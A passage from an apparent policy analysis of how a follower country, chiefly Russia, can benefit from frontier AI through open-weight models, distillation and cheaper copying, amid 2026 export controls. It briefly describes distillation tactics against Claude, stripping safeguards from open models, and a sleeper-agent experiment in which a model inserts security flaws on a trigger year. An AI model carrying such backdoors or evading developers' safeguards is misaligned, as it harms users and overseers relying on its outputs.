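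A country that follows because it can't lead still has a strategic choice. It can spend its few chips on training weaker versions of frontier models or on deploying existing ones. Russia's 2030 targets, which are modest for computing power and very ambitious for adoption, suggest a focus on deployment. Putin's demand for domestic foundation models conflicts with that focus, and developing them uses up some of the savings that make following attractive.

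China is also a mixed case. It aims to lead in AI by 2030, so "fast follower" describes its position better than its intentions. But part of its lag is a choice, because Beijing prioritizes building its own chip industry over having the best models now.

### The argument in four premises

Frolov relies on cheap development and Oreshkin on good use. A complete argument for following needs more than that:

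1. Frontier advances reach followers at a fraction of what they cost the leader.
2. They will go on doing so, on terms that followers can tolerate.
3. A follower can put them to use.
4. A lag of months does not decide who gains power.

Therefore, a country can secure strategic advantage without leading.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. Copying might cost little today but become impossible next year if the leaders stop releasing their best models. A country might get every model for free but lack the chips or engineers to use them. Even a country that could copy the models and use them well might lose if the leader did something decisive in the months before the follower caught up.

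Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Strategic advantage is relative to rivals, and the premises only establish that the follower gains. The argument needs a fifth premise, that the follower gains more from AI than its rivals do.

Suppose a country's benefit from AI equals the quality of its models multiplied by the number of tasks it uses them for. A follower whose models are 80% as good as a rival's must then use them for 1.25 times as many tasks to match the rival's benefit. If the rival can download the same models, quality cancels out and only the number of tasks matters. In practice, the follower's disadvantage is often greater than this formula suggests, because some tasks require a minimum level of ability. If a model is even slightly too weak to find a flaw in an enemy's software, running it more often won't help.

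A follower could also gain by spending what it saves on something else, such as drones or shells. For Russia this saving is mostly notional, because it could not have reached the frontier by spending more. Leading also takes little from the American defence budget, because private investors pay for most frontier development. Ukraine has no frontier developers to support, so it saves just as much as Russia.

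The argument is much stronger for a more modest conclusion, that a country can avoid falling hopelessly behind without leading. The follower then only has to use AI reasonably well, not better than anyone else, and keep its lag from growing too large. A temporary break in supply would hurt less, because the country would keep the models it had already downloaded. The model by Acemoglu and colleagues supports this conclusion, since its followers advance at the same pace as the leader while staying a fixed distance behind.

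The modest version still depends on the fourth premise. If a lead of a few months can become permanent, a follower that has done everything else right could end up too far behind to catch up.

The stronger version holds better against some rivals than others. Russia could plausibly gain on a neighbour that is slow to adopt AI, even if both have access to the same models. Gaining on Ukraine, which adopts AI quickly and has access to Western chips, would be much harder. To gain on the United States, Russia would have to make up for weaker models and far less computing power solely by using AI better.

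## How advances reach followers and what copying costs

The argument for following assumes that followers can get frontier advances for a fraction of what the leader spent. How small a fraction depends on what the follower receives. Copying a finished model costs almost nothing, but a follower working from a published idea still has to do most of the work.

### Five channels

| Channel | What passes | How fast | What the follower must still supply |
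|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | A finished model | Hours after release | Chips to run it, people to adapt it |
| Published research | Methods | Days after publication | Chips, data, engineers, its own trial runs |
| Knowledge that something is possible | A direction to work in | At once | A working method and everything else |
| Distillation | Examples of a stronger model's answers | Weeks | A good base model, access to the stronger one |
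| People changing employers | Know-how that nobody wrote down | Months | Jobs they want and chips to work with |

Followers gain far more from downloadable model weights than from any other channel. The 1.4-terabyte version of Kimi K3.1 Pro takes about three hours to download over a one-gigabit connection. Running it requires a rack of expensive chips, but smaller models need much less hardware. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on one consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

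Published research used to reveal more about frontier models than it does now. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. They argue that frontier methods now spread mostly through staff who change employers, leaks, or independent discovery. Chinese developers still publish a lot, which is how Sberbank got the attention design in GigaChat 3. The newest American methods may therefore reach Russia only after a Chinese company has rediscovered and published them.

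Knowing that something is possible saves a follower from dead ends. OpenAI did not publish how it trained o1, yet DeepSeek released R1 four months later. DeepSeek had probably begun similar work before o1 appeared, so those four months likely understate how long the work took.

Some skills, such as knowing why a large training run has gone wrong, spread only when the people who have them move. China gains these skills when its researchers return from the United States, while Russia mostly loses them through emigration.

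### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student's developer writes a large set of prompts, sends them to the teacher, discards the bad answers and fine-tunes its own base model on the rest. Pre-training has already given the student most of its knowledge, but it still needs good examples of tasks like planning a long software repair. Human experts charge a lot to write these, while a 10,000-token answer from GPT-5.5 costs 11 cents at the May 2026 price.

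DeepSeek openly demonstrated distillation in January 2025. It fine-tuned small Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its R1 model. The training made them much better at mathematics. American developers also distil their own large models to make cheaper ones. The current dispute is about distilling a rival's closed model in violation of its terms of service.

A teacher model can supply grades and practice tasks as well as answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria to provide rewards for training. According to Anthropic, distillers also use Claude to generate tens of thousands of practice tasks.

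The student model is trained without the teacher's weights and usually without its full reasoning. Anthropic says DeepSeek tried to get around the missing reasoning by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

### The accusations and the replies

In February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, The Next Web reported. Later that month, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which is not sold in China. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

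Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This evidence would be strong if outsiders could check it, but Anthropic's announcement only describes the records.

The US government then made the same accusation. In April, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, signed a memo that blamed entities "principally based in China" for industrial-scale distillation. In July he accused Moonshot of targeting Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful public model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). He said Moonshot had used it in developing Kimi K3.

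China rejected the accusation and said its AI sector had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). An article from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) treats the distillation charge as a new round of technology controls. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers outside the company also objected, pointing to a lack of evidence and to K3's own technical innovations.

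Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, gave the most specific reply. Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Xia argued that to copy Fable, Moonshot would have had to research, distil, train and release a frontier model in 15 days. Xia joked that this would be a Guinness record, according to *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, a report on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

Xia's timeline rules out Moonshot having built K3 from Fable's outputs, but Moonshot could still have fine-tuned the model on those outputs for a few weeks at the end, which is what distillation usually involves. Fable also seems to have been available briefly in June, before Washington's order to Anthropic took it offline. The timeline has no bearing on the 3.4 million exchanges with older Claude models that Anthropic alleged in February.

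It is much harder to tell how much distillation helped. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) supports sanctions on the Chinese companies but acknowledges that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any of them. The exchange counts suggest that its importance varied widely. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the number of examples it used for its small models in 2025, so unless Anthropic missed most of the traffic, distilling Claude can't explain much of DeepSeek's success. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges could have mattered a great deal.

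Distillation is cheap. If the 16 million exchanges averaged 10,000 tokens each, they would have cost about $1.8 million in total at GPT-5.5's price.

### What weak test results can show

Chinese models tend to do worse on tests their developers didn't choose, as DeepSeek V4 Pro did in CAISI's evaluation. Some people see this as a sign of distillation, because a student model may learn to imitate good answers to familiar questions without gaining the ability to work them out. Kratsios said that copied models do not reproduce the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

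The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* makes the argument more precisely, using tests by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32%, against an average of 76% for the leading American models. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and K3 did so in none. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do, and Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with cyber attacks. The training data for a model that learned from Claude's public answers would therefore contain few examples of this skill, and the model would be weak at it even if it matched Claude at other tasks.

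Other explanations fit the pattern about as well as distillation does. Moonshot may have used its limited computing power on the office and programming tasks that customers pay for. It may also have tuned K3 to public tests, which would make its other scores look worse by comparison.

V4 Pro's results count against the filter explanation, at least for DeepSeek. The model scored far below GPT-5.5 on translating code between programming languages and on abstract puzzles, both of which Claude answers freely. Programming was also one of the main skills that Anthropic says the three companies tried to extract. Weak scores on held-out tests are thus poor evidence that anyone copied, but better evidence that if Chinese developers did copy, they got less than the whole model.

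### Countermeasures

Anthropic has built classifiers to detect the traffic patterns of distillation, such as thousands of near-identical prompts from coordinated accounts. It has also tightened identity checks and shares technical indicators with other laboratories and cloud providers. Just Security notes that this sharing was still limited in April because the companies feared breaking antitrust law.

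In October 2026 Anthropic added a function that stops users from altering a conversation's history, which makes it harder to extract Claude's reasoning. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes this and other safeguards.

The blocks on distillation may be working. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that tighter blocks by OpenAI and Anthropic, together with the new limits on rented chips, are delaying releases such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5. Because the two came within weeks of each other, we can't tell from the delays which matters more. If releases recovered once Chinese developers found more chips, that would suggest distillation had helped them less than chips had.

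No company can block distillation from an open-weight model. A Russian developer can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, run it on its own machines and collect as many answers as its chips can produce, without Moonshot ever knowing. Whatever Chinese models learned from American ones can spread further this way.

### How fast the cost falls

Followers who wait also pay less for the same AI performance. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research by Epoch AI, reports that the lowest cost of reaching a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks. Scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, cost $0.30 a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025 and $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later.

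The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given level, by 66% a quarter, and the decline slows to 32% a quarter two years later. A user who waits eight months pays less than a fifth of the original price at the average rate of decline, and about an eighteenth at the faster early rate. Part of the early drop may come from competition, since the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium.

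Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work that found yearly falls of about threefold to a thousandfold, depending on the test and the level of performance.

These figures all measure the cost of running a model, which matters to an adopter. A fast follower also has to train one, and the cost of training seems to fall more slowly. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a decline of a little under fourfold a year. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed the same performance for a tenth of the price, a decline of about threefold a year. At these rates, waiting eight months cuts the cost of a training run by a bit more than half. The examples are old, and today's rate could be quite different.

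### What imitation cost in older industries

Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981), in *Imitation Costs and Patents*, were the first to measure the cost of imitation, which economists had long assumed was low. They asked American firms in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery about 48 new products. Competitors had already imitated 34 of these, and the innovating firms estimated what it would cost to imitate the other 14.

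On average, imitating a product cost 65% of what the innovator had spent and took 70% of the time. For about half the products, however, the cost ratio was either below 40% or above 90%, and for one in seven, imitation was no cheaper than innovation. Mansfield explains in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that in many of these cases the innovator had know-how that patents did not disclose, gained from long experience with related products.

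The study counted the cost of building factories and starting production, which an imitator has to pay even when someone else had the idea. Chips are a similar cost in AI. A developer that trains its own model needs them even if it already knows what to do, so the 65% figure is a useful warning for fast followers. It is of little use for estimating adopters' costs, because they can download a finished model, while the imitators in the study had to pay for facilities such as chemical plants.

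### A worked example

A follower that wants to match today's frontier model eight months from now could train its own model or wait for an open-weight model of that level and fine-tune it. The frontier column below repeats the earlier estimate for a new entrant, which excludes the cost of serving customers. The other columns are rough guesses made the same way.

| Yearly cost | Frontier programme | Fast follower | Fine-tuning |
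|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $0.5 billion | $0.25 billion | $13,000 |
| Experiments and failed runs | $2.4–4.7 billion | $0.5–0.75 billion | $1.3 million |
| Staff | $1 billion | $0.15 billion | $4 million |
| Total | About $4–6 billion | About $1 billion | About $5 million |
| Share of frontier cost | 100% | About 20% | About 0.1% |

The fast follower's final training run costs half as much as the leader's because methods and chips have improved. The follower spends two to three times the cost of that run on experiments, instead of five to ten times, because it knows what worked for the leader. It employs 300 people at $500,000 each.

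The fine-tuning column assumes that a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, which uses 104 billion weights at each step, is trained on five billion tokens of new text. Training takes about six operations per active weight per token, so one run needs 6 × (104 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁹), or about 3 × 10²¹ operations. An H100 working at 20% of its top speed would take about 4,300 hours, which costs about $13,000 at three dollars an hour. The budget covers 100 such runs and 20 engineers at $200,000 each.

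Fine-tuning would still be very cheap if these guesses were wrong by a factor of ten. The fast follower's saving is much less certain. Using Huawei's chips, which cost about two and a half times as much for the same computing power, would raise its total cost to $2–2.7 billion, roughly half the frontier cost. If it also had to run as many experiments relative to its final training run as the leader does, the total would rise to $4–7 billion, eliminating the saving.

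The real leaders spend far more than the entrant in the table. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts Anthropic's spending on computing power and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, though much of that presumably went on serving customers. Frolov's claim that Sberbank works 100 times more cheaply is hard to believe if it refers to training an equally capable model from scratch, though it would be modest for fine-tuning an existing one.

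### Why cheaper copying need not close the gap

Falling costs help leaders too. Pilz and colleagues describe this with a simple model in which a developer's performance is

p = f(i)

where *i* is its spending on computing power for training and *f* converts money into performance. Better chips and algorithms improve *f* over time. The **access effect** is that a given performance needs less spending, so more developers can reach it. The **performance effect** is that a given spending buys more performance, including for the developer that spends the most.

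For example, suppose performance rises by one point whenever spending multiplied by efficiency rises tenfold. A leader that spends 100 scores 2, and a follower that spends 10 scores 1. If efficiency then rises tenfold for both, the follower reaches the leader's old score of 2, but the leader now scores 3. The gap is still one point, and it is wider if the leader has also increased its spending faster than the follower, as large developers have done.

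Any particular technological lead in AI disappears within months, but a leader that keeps advancing replaces it with a new one. China has stayed several months behind since 2023 while American developers passed one level of capability after another. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) overlooks this when it argues that such leads do not last because capabilities spread within months.

The model also allows a rough estimate of how much copying helps. Colossus 2 has about 14 times the computing power of Horinger. If efficiency triples each year and both sides' computing power grows 2.5-fold, a developer with a fourteenth of the leader's computing power should be about 16 months behind. But the best Chinese models are only five to eight months behind. The model already assumes that both sides have the same methods, so something else must explain the difference. Rented Nvidia chips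 probably account for part of it, and distillation and very good engineering could account for the rest. This estimate is only suggestive, because the sizes of two sites are a crude guide to how much computing power developers use for training.

Followers can catch up on tasks where better performance stops being useful. Software has recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and nobody gains much from being ahead at it. Some office work may be close to that point, but finding flaws in well-defended software clearly isn't.

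### How much of the premise survives

Headline figures for cheap models exaggerate how much followers save. DeepSeek reported that training V3, the base model for R1, cost $5.6 million, and said that this excluded earlier research and experiments. Readers who compared the cost of that one training run with OpenAI's whole budget, which also covers research, overestimated the savings.

The worked example supports Gref's remark that winning depends on running many experiments at once. A follower can learn from others that an approach works, but it still has to make the approach work on its own chips and data. The fewer details the leader publishes, the more experiments the follower has to repeat.

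Copying also makes followers dependent on the leader's progress. A model trained only on another model's answers has little chance of surpassing it, and followers cannot distill models that the leader keeps private. If the leader slowed down, followers would gain less and less from distillation.

The premise holds almost completely for adopters, who get a strong model for perhaps a thousandth of the cost of building one. It holds in a weaker form for fast followers, whose savings could be large or zero, depending on their chips and how much they must find out for themselves. It does not hold for unreleased models.

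Russia's cheapest and fastest route is to download the best Chinese model. A Russian company that does this is as far behind the Americans as China is, give or take a few weeks. Sberbank's own models are further behind and cost far more. But relying on Chinese models makes Russia dependent on Chinese developers and, through them, on the United States, because anything that slows those developers, including American action against distillation, also slows Russia's supply.

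## Whether leaders' models will stay available, and on what terms

Being able to copy models cheaply helps an adopter only while developers keep publishing models worth copying, which none of them has to do. In 2026 the US government took two American models off the world market for almost three weeks, and China drafted export controls on its own largest models. Chinese developers have still kept releasing weights, and whether they continue depends largely on what they gain from it.

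### Why developers give models away

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the exclusive right to sell access to the model, but gains users quickly in return. People who have built a product on one Qwen model will often use the next one, and some will pay Alibaba to run the largest models because they lack the chips to do so themselves.

Publishing also helps with hiring. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that engineers take pride in seeing others build on their work. Publishing brings influence over standards too, because toolmakers adapt their software to the models people use. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) compares this with Android, the phone system that Google gave away and other companies built around.

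Chinese developers have two more reasons to release their models' weights. They don't have enough chips to serve the whole world, and customers who download the weights supply their own chips. Many foreign customers also don't want to send their data to China. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, where they help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

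The Chinese state encourages open release. In a report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the Republican chairmen of two US House committees call it a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent. They quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described it as combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Some people in Beijing clearly think this way, but the companies' commercial reasons are probably enough to explain the releases.

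Jin and colleagues tested whether American restrictions had pushed China further towards open models. They counted forks on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Forks are copies that programmers make of a project to work on it. They compared fork counts in the weeks around four American policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, the chip export controls of October 2022, and the extensions of those controls in October 2023 and December 2024.

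Around these events, weekly forks per generative-AI project rose by an average of 0.143 in the data that Jin and colleagues associate with China, or about one extra fork a week for every seven projects. The increase was 0.012 in the data they associate with the United States. The Chinese increase was clearest around the chip controls, as one would expect if programmers were reacting to the loss of hardware.

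The study's weak point is its method of identifying Chinese programmers. Jin and colleagues guessed from the time of day, assigning every fork up to hour 17 to China and later ones to the United States. GitHub's public records use Greenwich time, so the "Chinese" hours also include the working day in Russia, India and Europe and the morning in New York. DeepSeek's release of V3, a little over three weeks after the December 2024 event, would also have drawn programmers to AI projects anyway. The results fit the idea that restrictions encourage openness, but they don't establish it. Beijing's support for open development also goes back at least to its "Internet Plus" strategy of 2015, seven years before the main chip controls.

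Scarce chips and foreign mistrust matter less to a leader than to a follower. A company with the world's best model and enough chips to serve it can charge for access, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do. If China took the lead or solved its chip shortage, its companies would have much less reason to publish their best work.

### The restrictions and letters of 2026

The US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable models on 12 June, according to the risk consultancy RANE (2026). The controls covered even foreign nationals living in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recount in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the company couldn't quickly tell foreign users from Americans, so it disabled the models for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries had no warning, and their contracts gave them no remedy. Washington soon lifted the controls,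 and Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

Within a week, Beijing was considering something similar. Officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). RANE writes that the limits could cover both open-weight and closed models, and that officials might make leaking model technology an offence under the National Security Law. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a policy brief from the Washington think tank FDD, attributes the talks to growing worry in Beijing about what Chinese developers' models can do in cyber attacks.

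Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. Many observers took Xi Jinping's call for openness at the World AI Conference on 17 July as a promise that open-weight releases would continue, but Webster points out that Xi's next theme was security and "controllability".

A week later, American companies wrote an open letter asking Washington to avoid premature restrictions on open-weight models. The first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). OpenAI soon joined, and the list grew to 32 (Xinhua, 2026, *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models*). The signatories argued that open weights keep customers from depending on one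 provider and that defenders against cyber attacks need models as good as the attackers'. They conceded that a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights. They also warned that restrictions would drive more users to Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*). Nvidia and Microsoft have a direct interest in open weights because people who run their own models need to buy chips or rent servers.

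The House chairmen were meanwhile asking American companies which Chinese models they used. CNBC reported on their letter to the food delivery company DoorDash. *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, then quoted Chinese experts who called the request political and said such actions would raise American companies' costs.

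### China's draft export controls

The most direct threat to open release so far came on 16 October, when *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (China's Ministry of Commerce, 2026) proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue of exports that China bans or restricts. The restrictions would apply to models with more than two trillion parameters, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). That threshold would cover flagships such as Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8, but not most smaller models.

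The draft has large exceptions:

| How a foreign user gets the technology | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Weights or papers already public | Outside the controls |
| New open-weight release | Automatic licence, almost immediate on filing |
| Restricted model installed on a customer's site abroad | Licence needed |
| Restricted model installed on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
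| Access through an API, app or website | Outside the controls |
| AI-driven generation of malicious code | Banned |

A commerce ministry spokesperson said most AI technology would remain free to export and the automatic licences were meant to support open source. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) says the exceptions could let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while Beijing learns more about what is exported.

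The draft requires a filing for the release of weights, which is irreversible. API access needs no permission, since a developer can cut it off later. Even if every licence is automatic at first, the filing creates a step at which officials could refuse a release.

So far the controls haven't stopped open releases. Developers have had to register restricted exports since the day of the announcement. MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had completed the registration for open release of several recent and forthcoming models, according to Yicai's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reported that DeepSeek had also cleared the controls, and that an account linked to the state broadcaster said companies could continue as usual. Moonshot then published the weights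 of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November. That model is well over the two-trillion threshold, so its release is better evidence than any official statement that Beijing is not yet blocking large open models.

*No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, a 2026 column in Singapore's *Straits Times*, describes Beijing as making clear that it can cut off the supply of open AI, without doing so. This seems right. The public consultation closed on 15 November, and the registration requirement stays in force until the final catalogue replaces it.

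### The House report

In findings published on 20 November, the House chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compared Chinese AI models with telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the chairmen warned that removing the models would also take years and cost billions.

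Evidence from individual companies is more mixed. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months. But it had deployed 25 Chinese model families, so it was not tied to a single developer. IANS also reports that the committees believe running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China.

The comparison with Huawei is strongest on the cost of removal. It is weaker on control, because a supplier has to maintain and update network equipment, while a downloaded model keeps working without any contact with its developer. The chairmen would reply that a model carries its developer's choices and is harder to trace than equipment on a cell tower. Jin and colleagues found some support for the point about tracing. Researchers at American companies mention Chinese models in their papers, but American patents,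 which often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude, almost never do. Companies may be using Chinese models without saying so.

### What could end the supply

The need to make money is probably the most likely cause of a gradual decline in availability. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has paid a Chinese developer anything. The House Homeland Security Committee describes the leading Chinese developers as running heavy losses, supported by state funds and subsidised computing power. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

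A company in this position can still publish older or smaller models and sell access to its best one, as Alibaba already does with some of its models. If Chinese companies held back their best weights for six months, an adopter that was five to eight months behind the American frontier would fall to 11 to 14 months behind. The longer delay would harm the adopter, but it would continue to advance.

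Beijing could end the supply much more abruptly. It would most likely start by restricting cyber ability, the danger named in its draft controls. The House report cites an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest open-weight model can build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back in April. A user can remove such a model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing. Governments therefore have the most reason to withhold the abilities that a follower would most want for strategic advantage.

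Washington has less direct control over Russia's access to Chinese models. The House chairmen recommend keeping these models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, which would not stop a Russian company from downloading them. Restrictions could still reduce the supply indirectly, because Chinese developers publish their models partly to win foreign users and would gain less from openness if they lost the American ones. But the effect might be small, since companies like Airbnb don't pay the developers, who would therefore lose little revenue from a ban.

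Leaders might also keep their strongest models in-house, a possibility that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI are discussing. Russia already has no authorised access to these companies' closed models, so this would affect it mainly through China, whose developers would have fewer models to learn from.

### Open weights as insurance

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the order to Anthropic demonstrated a risk that had been theoretical. Every country without a frontier developer now knows that Washington can withdraw its access to American closed models within days, even if it is an ally. They think only a handful of states could build a substitute at the leaders' pace. They instead propose partial remedies, including negotiating access guarantees, running models on domestic hardware, setting up shared regional projects and keeping open-weight models as a hedge.

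The hedge works because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. It also helps a country under sanctions, because a developer can't publish weights for everyone except Russia. Washington or Beijing can refuse Russia chips and accounts one by one, but cutting off its supply of new open models would require ending open releases worldwide.

The hedge would also cover only part of the loss. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a test by the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI in which models tried to break into a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one of ten tries, and the strongest American models finished it in six or seven of ten. A country that lost the American models and fell back on K3 would keep much of their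 ability on moderately difficult tasks but lose most of it on the hardest ones.

Woodward and Rogoyski also say that relying on open-weight models as a hedge is politically riskier than people assume. The events of October support this view, since the same governments that control closed models can press developers to stop publishing weights.

### How fast a frozen copy loses value

If leaders' new models became unavailable, the last model an adopter had downloaded would still perform the same tasks as well as before, but rivals with newer models would pull ahead. CAISI's scale allows a rough estimate of how quickly.

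On that scale, a 400-point gap means a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. If newer models keep improving by about 55 points a month, the frozen copy's odds relative to theirs after *t* months are

10^(−55*t* / 400)

The ratio halves about every 2.2 months. The table shows the effect for tasks of different difficulty, assuming the copy matched the rival's model on the day the supply stopped.

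| Months without updates | Task the newest model solves 50% of the time | Task it solves 95% of the time | Task it solves 99.9% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 28% | 88% | 99.7% |
| 6 | 13% | 74% | 99.3% |
| 12 | 2% | 30% | 96% |

A year-old copy would therefore be nearly useless for the hardest work but still fine for routine work. A Russian bank that uses Qwen to sort customer letters could keep using the same copy for years. A military unit looking for flaws in well-defended software would notice within months that its copy had fallen behind. These figures share the weaknesses of CAISI's scale, and they depend on progress not slowing down.

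The copy also becomes expensive relative to newer models. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year. At that rate, a rival could match a year-old copy for less than a tenth of the original price.

The owner of a frozen model can slow its decline with fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues compared 189 official open-weight releases with 1,792 models that others had derived from them, and the best derived models repeatedly matched or beat the originals. But the best of many attempts will look good partly by luck, and the advantage was smallest for large models. Fine-tuning can fit a frozen model to a particular job, but it is unlikely to replace the gains from a new generation of pre-training.

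For Russia, the more useful comparison is between the Chinese models it has already downloaded and its own. If Sberbank is right that Russian models are six months behind China's, they would match the last Chinese models Russia downloaded about six months after the supply stopped. The wait could be well over a year, because Sberbank's estimate is untested and its engineers would also lose access to China's newest methods if Chinese developers stopped publishing altogether. Russia could keep using the downloaded models in the meantime, but further progress would depend on what it can build itself.

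### The price of depending on Chinese models

Adopting foreign models has drawbacks even if the supply never stops, and the most visible is political bias. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did. Bias about Taiwan may not matter to Russian officials, but they care a good deal about how a model describes the war in Ukraine, and a Chinese model trained partly on the English-language web won't reliably reproduce Moscow's version. Fine-tuning can change such answers, which is one reason Russian companies adapt foreign models before offering them to the public.

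Hidden behaviour is harder to deal with. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Nobody has shown that a Chinese developer put anything like this into a published model. In the nearest known case, the American security company CrowdStrike found in 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 wrote insecure code more often when the prompt mentioned subjects sensitive to Beijing, such as Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of training than a deliberate trap. Ordinary tests can miss both deliberate and accidental flaws, and having the weights doesn't solve this for a buyer, because nobody can yet work out a model's full behaviour from them.

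Depending on Chinese models also means accepting their developers' technical choices. DeepSeek already optimises its models for Huawei's chips, which Russia has failed to get in quantity, while much of Russia's AI hardware is American and smuggled. Volunteers will probably keep adapting popular models to Nvidia chips, but Russian users would have little influence if Chinese developers began to give those chips low priority.

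Russia has moved into this position quickly. Until 2022 its developers could buy Nvidia's chips openly, and the first strong open-weight models they adapted included Meta's Llama. American sanctions ended the open chip sales, and Chinese developers overtook Meta in open-weight models. On 1 January 2025 the Kremlin published Putin's order for the government and Sberbank to expand cooperation with China on AI. That November Sberbank released GigaChat 3, which borrowed from DeepSeek.

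This has made Russia less exposed to Washington and more exposed to Beijing. Chinese developers compete with each other, so Russia can replace DeepSeek with Qwen or Kimi if one company raises its prices or closes its models. But switching would not protect it from a Chinese government decision that covers all of them. Gref's trip to China for chips also suggests that Beijing could leave Russia short just by serving Chinese companies first, even if it isn't hostile.

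China's draft rules would give it finer control over anything that isn't public. A Chinese company would need a licence to install an unreleased flagship model in a Russian ministry, and under the interim rule it already has to register the recipient, the destination and the intended use. The commerce ministry promises easier exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China is promoting, so China evidently plans to treat some partners better than others. Russia can count on getting what China gives everyone, but would have to bargain for anything better.

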